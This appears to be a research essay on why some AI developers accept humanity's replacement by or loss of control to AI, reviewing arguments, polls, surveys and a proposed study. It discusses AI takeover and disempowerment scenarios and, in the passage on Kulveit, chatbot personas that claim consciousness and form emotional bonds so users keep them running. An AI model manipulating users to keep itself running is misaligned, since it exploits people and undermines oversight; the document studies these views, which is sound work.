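Ball says he despises the consensus, and his first objection is that its supporters have a poor record. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted much higher unemployment and much less human control than we now have. This is a good reason to distrust their timing, but a weaker reason to doubt the outcome they predict, because wages rise before they collapse in Kulveit and colleagues' model of gradual disempowerment.

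Ball proposes instead that people use AI to extend their own abilities, so that each becomes "not a transhuman, but a man expanded". A retired teacher, for example, might use AI to go through the county's accounts line by line and question the council about them. Crawford would approve, but the teacher also needs a council that has to answer. Ball admits that the industry lacks "a positive vision for our institutional future". He also accepts that he may be wrong, and that people may have to give up many basic principles of liberalism if autonomous AI companies start to outcompete human ones.

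His job lets him see the industry up close but also gives him a stake in the argument, since OpenAI's leaders were publicly rejecting handovers the same month the company published his essay. His ties to progress research go back to the start of his writing career, which, according to the *Biography* on his website, began in the Artificial Intelligence & Progress Project at George Mason University's Mercatus Center.

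A silent consensus is hard to verify because people don't publish it. Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has disavowed it. But some people in the industry do talk the way Ball describes, such as the AI company employee who told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome." Teslo has also said that some people in San Francisco feel they can't stop on their own and so want an outside force to stop them, which nobody who thought succession was good would want.

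*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes an interview in which Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, said that AI would make nearly everyone permanently unemployable and dependent on welfare. Lin agreed that this would make people angry and said they should be angry at him and everyone else developing AI. He wasn't worried about meeting angry people, because "we live in a bubble".

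Resignation could explain why someone with humanist values seems untroubled by AI succession. They might think losing control to AI would be a catastrophe and still see no point in campaigning against it, just as people who dread death don't usually campaign against it. An interviewer could tell resigned humanists from successionists by asking whether they would prevent the outcome if they could do so without sacrificing anything, since only the resigned humanists would.

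### Relief from an uncomfortable thought

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit offers the less flattering explanation that believing in succession makes people feel better. He starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. An idea can help by improving predictions, as when someone learns that a certain kind of dark cloud means rain. It can also help by resolving a conflict between a person's existing beliefs. Psychologists call the discomfort of such a conflict cognitive dissonance. If many people share this discomfort, an idea that relieves it can spread whether or not the idea is true.

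Kulveit thinks AI causes this discomfort in five ways:

- **Building it:** Most people who work on advancing AI know the argument that humans might not stay in control of much more powerful minds. They carry on anyway, though almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story.
- **Becoming obsolete:** It is sad to think that machines will make human skills and achievements matter less.
- **Extinction:** The possibility is so dreadful that people look for reasons to think it unlikely or not so bad.
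- **Losing:** People want to be on the winning side of history, so they feel pressure to embrace whatever seems inevitable.
- **Progress:** Centuries of experience have taught people that technology makes life better, and warnings about AI contradict this.

He expects the discomfort to grow as very powerful AI gets closer, and to be worst for people whose friends and colleagues are building it.

Beliefs that relieve the discomfort can spread without anyone deliberately inventing them, because people combine old ideas in new ways and repeat the combinations they like. Ideally, such a belief would let AI developers see themselves as heroes on the right side of history and expect a good future. Many developers get much of this reassurance from thinking that AI is safer in their hands than in a rival's, that they must stay close to the work to make it safer, or that the risk is not very high.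 Kulveit considers successionism a less common but unsurprising solution.

Successionists can build their case from ideas that are already popular. Some ideas make humanity seem less worth keeping, such as Faggella's complaint that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. Others make AI successors seem more deserving, by describing them as our children or by treating loyalty to humans as bigotry. Still others make humanity's defeat seem inevitable. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, for instance, have written that our "only real choice" is whether to speed up the technological revolution ourselves or wait for others to start it.

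Kulveit also includes the celebration of power and struggle, which he finds in Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. The manifesto adapts a passage by Filippo Marinetti, who founded the Futurist art movement and helped write the Fascist Manifesto. But Andreessen says people will always be the masters of technology, so someone can evidently enjoy this style without wanting machines to take over.

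Chatbots may also spread successionist ideas. A persona that claims to be conscious and forms an emotional bond with its user is more likely to get the user to keep it running and tell others about it. Personas that talk about partnership between humans and AI may therefore survive longer than others. AI companies discourage such personas because they want assistants that appear harmless, and they often instruct their assistants to deny being conscious. Kulveit considers the overall effect unclear.

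Kulveit recognises that none of this shows successionism is false. He thinks it is false, but argues for that separately. An accountant who badly wants the company to be solvent may still have added up the figures correctly, and we can only find out by checking them. Similarly, Shiller's argument for artificial replacement is no stronger or weaker because it makes some AI developers feel good about their work.

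Alarm about AI can also be explained psychologically. Commenting on Kulveit's essay, Richard Ngo said that someone could write a very similar one about AI safety, and he called it bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. People who think AI will probably kill everyone gain an urgent mission and a community that shares it. Another commenter recalled Tyler Cowen's suggestion that part of the belief's appeal is the feeling of having a secret, momentous insight. People trying to save the world are also much more obviously heroes than people trying to replace it. Kulveit replied that he has overlapping concerns about the spread of belief in doom and has notes on it.

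Kulveit still thinks successionism needs a special explanation. People stop at red lights because the rule is useful, but successionism doesn't help anyone predict events or avoid a crash, and he says almost no philosophers endorse it, though Shiller does. Kulveit is right that questions about ultimate value are so hard that clever people can find a profound-sounding argument for almost anything. That is a reason to be careful about every position on succession, including his.

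His account fits the researcher in New York who was "okay" with human extinction "on the cosmic level" better than it fits Lin. Lin thinks people should be angry at him, which he presumably would not think if he had found a comforting belief. Some people may feel relief and others resignation.

Relief could also work together with humanism. Someone who sees progress as growing intelligence can settle the conflict between "progress is good" and "AI may replace us" by deciding that replacement is progress. A humanist can't do that, but can decide that AI is unlikely to replace us. The same discomfort could then make one technology enthusiast a successionist and another an optimist about the risks, depending on their values.

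Researchers would have to follow people over time to tell the two explanations apart. If relief matters most, employees should become more accepting of succession after they join an AI company and less accepting after they leave. If humanism matters most, people who took the job with humanist values should still reject succession five years later. Comparing employees with outsiders at one point in time wouldn't be enough, because people who already like the idea of succession may be more willing to take the job.

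### Temperament, career and money

Temperament could make humanism seem to affect writers' views when it doesn't. Suppose 80 per cent of anxious writers and 30 per cent of calm ones object to a comfortable future without human control, whatever their values. Suppose also that 80 out of 100 humanist writers are anxious, compared with 20 out of 100 other writers. Then 70 of the humanists will object (64 anxious and 6 calm), but 40 of the others will (16 anxious and 24 calm). Humanism makes no difference in this invented example, and comparing anxious humanists with other anxious writers would show this, because 80 per cent of each group object.

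Anxious people tend to worry about many things, so if temperament explains the split, the writers who fear AI should also be unusually worried about asteroids, pandemics and their own health. If humanism explains it, the concern should be narrower, and even a calm person who values agency should call the house by the lake scenario a catastrophe when asked to assume that it happens.

A career can affect people's opinions without making them feel guilty or relieved. A young researcher whose supervisor, friends and future employers all expect a handover hears the arguments for it every day and may be penalized for disagreeing. Researchers could test this by comparing people with similar values who took jobs in different places. The best evidence would come from people whose workplace was decided partly by luck, such as applicants whom two companies rated equally but only one hired.

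Some commentators allege a financial motive. In *The death of humanity*, a *Fortune* commentary, Messer (2026) claims that everyone selling the story of humanity's end "is selling you something". Johnston (2026) makes the opposite accusation in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, arguing that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting attacks on people who warn about AI because they want the technology left unregulated. He concedes that many well-funded groups are trying hard to publicise the risks.

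Both accusations could be true. An AI company may profit from public calm, which lets it keep building, and also from public fear, because a dangerous product sounds powerful. Safety organisations need worried donors. Because money is available for so many positions, we learn little from the fact that someone is paid for theirs.

Money probably influences people's views about regulation more than their views about succession. A licensing law could cost a shareholder in an AI company a lot of money next year, while whether humans or machines govern in 2200 won't affect next year's dividend. Shareholders may still prefer a philosophy that makes AI sound important.

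Anonymous surveys would help, because people have less reason to protect a financial interest when nobody knows who they are. Researchers could also use Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 as a natural test, by questioning employees while most of their wealth is in company shares and again after they have sold many of those shares. If the employees' judgement of a handover to AI changed but their values didn't, money would be a better explanation than humanism.

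### What podcast guests disagree about

*Why They Disagree*, which first appeared in December 2025, looks at arguments instead of motives. The September 2026 version covers 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models extracted what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI and broke it into conclusions and supporting premises. DeepSeek and Claude each did every task separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their work with the source and produced the final version. Two human reviewers checked 200 chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

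The method sorts premises into five kinds. Factual premises are about how things are now, forecasts are about how they will be, causal premises are about what leads to what, evaluative premises are about what is desirable, and definitional premises are about what words mean. Speakers often leave out premises that their arguments need, so the models also fill these in. For example, someone who says "this would kill everyone, so we mustn't build it" has left out the evaluative premise that killing everyone is bad.

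The models found 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 were about existential risk: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 7,526 of these, one person could not consistently hold both conclusions. The researchers then used the models to find the incompatible claims behind each conflict and the root disagreements among them, which would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

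The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both think human extinction is unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects people's AI assistants to block persuasive attacks by other AIs, much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy compares permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the software would have to stay free of bugs indefinitely while it modified itself.

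Across all the disputes about existential risk, the average pair of arguments looked like this:

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The remaining disagreements were about definitions. Speakers disagreed about values less often than one would expect from how often values came up. An earlier project reached a similar conclusion, even though its opposing experts had months together to find any hidden conflict of values.

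This is strong evidence that forecasts and beliefs about causes dominate public arguments about existential risk. It is much weaker evidence about humanism, because nearly everyone agrees that extinction without successors would be terrible. Disagreement about values should appear when people discuss conscious successors or a comfortable life under AI rule.

The study also compares optimists only with pessimists, so it misses the comparison that matters most here. A humanist who expects AI to serve people and a successionist who expects it to replace them with something better may both count as optimists. The study would then never compare them, and the 11.1 per cent wouldn't reflect their disagreement about values.

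The study also groups chains that rely on the same causal story. A common pessimistic story, found in 14 chains from 12 speakers, is that a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for humans. One optimistic story, found in 10 chains from 10 speakers, is that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Another, found in six chains, is that AI lacks the drives that would make it harmful, because people design it and it didn't evolve. A humanist or a successionist could believe any of these stories, since none is about whether conscious successors would be welcome.

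Arguments about AI companions may be a better guide to how people would discuss the house by the lake. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, told Fridman that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. In this comparison, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute this but prefers real human contact. Differences in values account for 33.4 per cent of disagreements about AI and human relationships, and differences in premises account for 25.6 per cent, though the sample is too small to rule out chance as the cause of the gap. Similarly, someone who objects to permanent comfort under AI rule can accept every measurement of the family's happiness and still think something important is missing.

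### What the public wants

The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults, about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo published a summary of the results on 28 November 2026.

| Position, as Teslo summarises it | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
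| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Only 20 per cent welcomed a world without work, and another 15 per cent were unsure. Teslo compares this result with a poll in which 17 per cent of voters supported the killing of a health insurance executive.

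Sampling error could move these figures by about 2 percentage points either way, too little to overturn any of the larger majorities. Question wording could matter more, since the share who view an AI-run future negatively is eight points higher than the share who reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI, though the two ideas sound very similar.

Teslo thinks most people sense that such futures would take away the power they now have through their work and their place in institutions. That may be right, but the poll can't show it. Someone might oppose a world without work because they value being useful, or because they expect to lose their salary and don't believe the government will replace it. The second reason is a prediction about money and has little to do with agency.

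The answers also don't separate humanists from other people who want humans in charge. Maryland's governor objected to a handover because of Genesis, and many Americans may object for the same reason. Crawford himself might not join the 68 per cent, since he expects AI managers to make many important decisions while humans act as the board of directors.

Still, the poll shows that a progress writer who rejects rule by AI agrees with most Americans, few of whom can have got the idea from a philosophy of progress. Perhaps most people are humanists of some kind without using the word. Or perhaps the wish to keep control is so common that progress writers would have it whatever they thought progress was for. Either way, people who would give control away are the unusual ones, so their view is what needs explaining. Researchers who studied only alarmed humanists would learn little about it.

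The question about the button is useful because people can say what they want without first deciding whether anyone could really stop AI. But someone who pushed it would also give up any medicines that better AI might discover, so a humanist could reasonably refuse. An improved button would prevent only a permanent loss of human control. Asking employees of AI companies about that button anonymously would properly test Ball's explanation, because it would distinguish resigned employees, who would push it, from committed handoverists, who wouldn't.

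### What AI researchers think

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. They asked others how likely it was that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10 per cent.

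The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the difference shows how unsteady such estimates are. The question also combines the paper-clip disaster with a severe version of life without control, and it asks how likely they are, not how bad. So a researcher who would welcome conscious heirs and one who would die to prevent them could both answer 5 per cent. The survey is three years old, and the researchers have since seen AI do things that many of them thought were decades away.

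Figures on support for a handover are much less reliable. Williams reports an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports one, and that support is higher inside the AI companies. Teslo, a writer who had recently moved to San Francisco, made the estimate informally, without a poll. Even if Teslo had chosen 40 people at random and 14 of them had supported a handover, the true share could easily be anywhere from 20 to 50 per cent. The people a writer meets at parties and talks aren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

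Her estimate and the Blue Rose poll also don't show that the public is as keen on AI rule as the safety community. In the poll, 41 per cent of Americans didn't reject living under AI rule, but some of them were probably unsure. Supporting a handover isn't the same as successionism either. Teslo writes that successionism doesn't seem common even in San Francisco, and that most people there want humanity to survive.

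### A survey that could test humanism

None of these studies measures both humanist values and concern about AI in the same progress writers. The podcast study records what people argue, the Blue Rose poll covers the general public, and Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for probabilities. A survey measuring both in progress writers would be fairly cheap, because progress studies is a small community.

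The researchers could begin with everyone who has written for *Works in Progress* and a few similar publications, including people who have never mentioned AI. They would also need technology enthusiasts from outside the movement, such as supporters of effective accelerationism and people who attend events about worthy successors.

Surveys should measure respondents' values before any mention of AI. One question might describe an island whose people are healthy, rich and content, but whose laws come from a wise foreign council that they can never dismiss. If respondents consider this a serious loss, they value agency. Other questions could ask whether progress would matter if it made no one's life better, and whether animal suffering matters apart from human sympathy. Readers who don't know the writers' opinions about AI could also rate what those writers wrote about progress before 2020.

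A few weeks later, the same people would judge each possible future on the assumption that it will certainly happen:

- Everyone dies, and only unconscious machines remain.
- Humans choose to have fewer children and die out, leaving conscious AIs with excellent lives.
- The same AIs take over by killing everyone.
- People live long, comfortable lives under an AI government that they can never remove.
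- People govern, with AI doing most of the work.

Respondents would score each future from 0 to 100, with an option to call it unacceptable whatever its benefits, because some people believe in rights that no benefit can outweigh. They would then estimate how likely each future is and say whether they would push the improved button. The survey should also ask about their general worries, religion, training, employer and shareholdings.

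The researchers could then estimate an equation such as

J = a + b₁F + b₂G + b₃T + b₄C + b₅M

J is how bad a person considers permanent comfort under AI rule. F is how much they value human flourishing, and G is how much they value agency. T measures anxiety, C closeness to AI development and M financial interest. Each b is how much J changes when one of these increases by one unit and the others stay the same. If the humanist explanation is right, b₂, the coefficient for agency, will be clearly above zero. If b₂ is close to zero and b₃, the coefficient for anxiety, is large, temperament is the better explanation, at least for this future. A separate equation for peaceful replacement would show whether valuing human flourishing matters more in that case.

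The researchers would need about 85 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3 between agency and judgement. They would need more, perhaps several hundred, to separate agency from temperament and career, especially if people who work on AI also tend to be calm. Repeating the survey every year would show whether a writer who joined an AI company changed their mind about the island as well as about AI.
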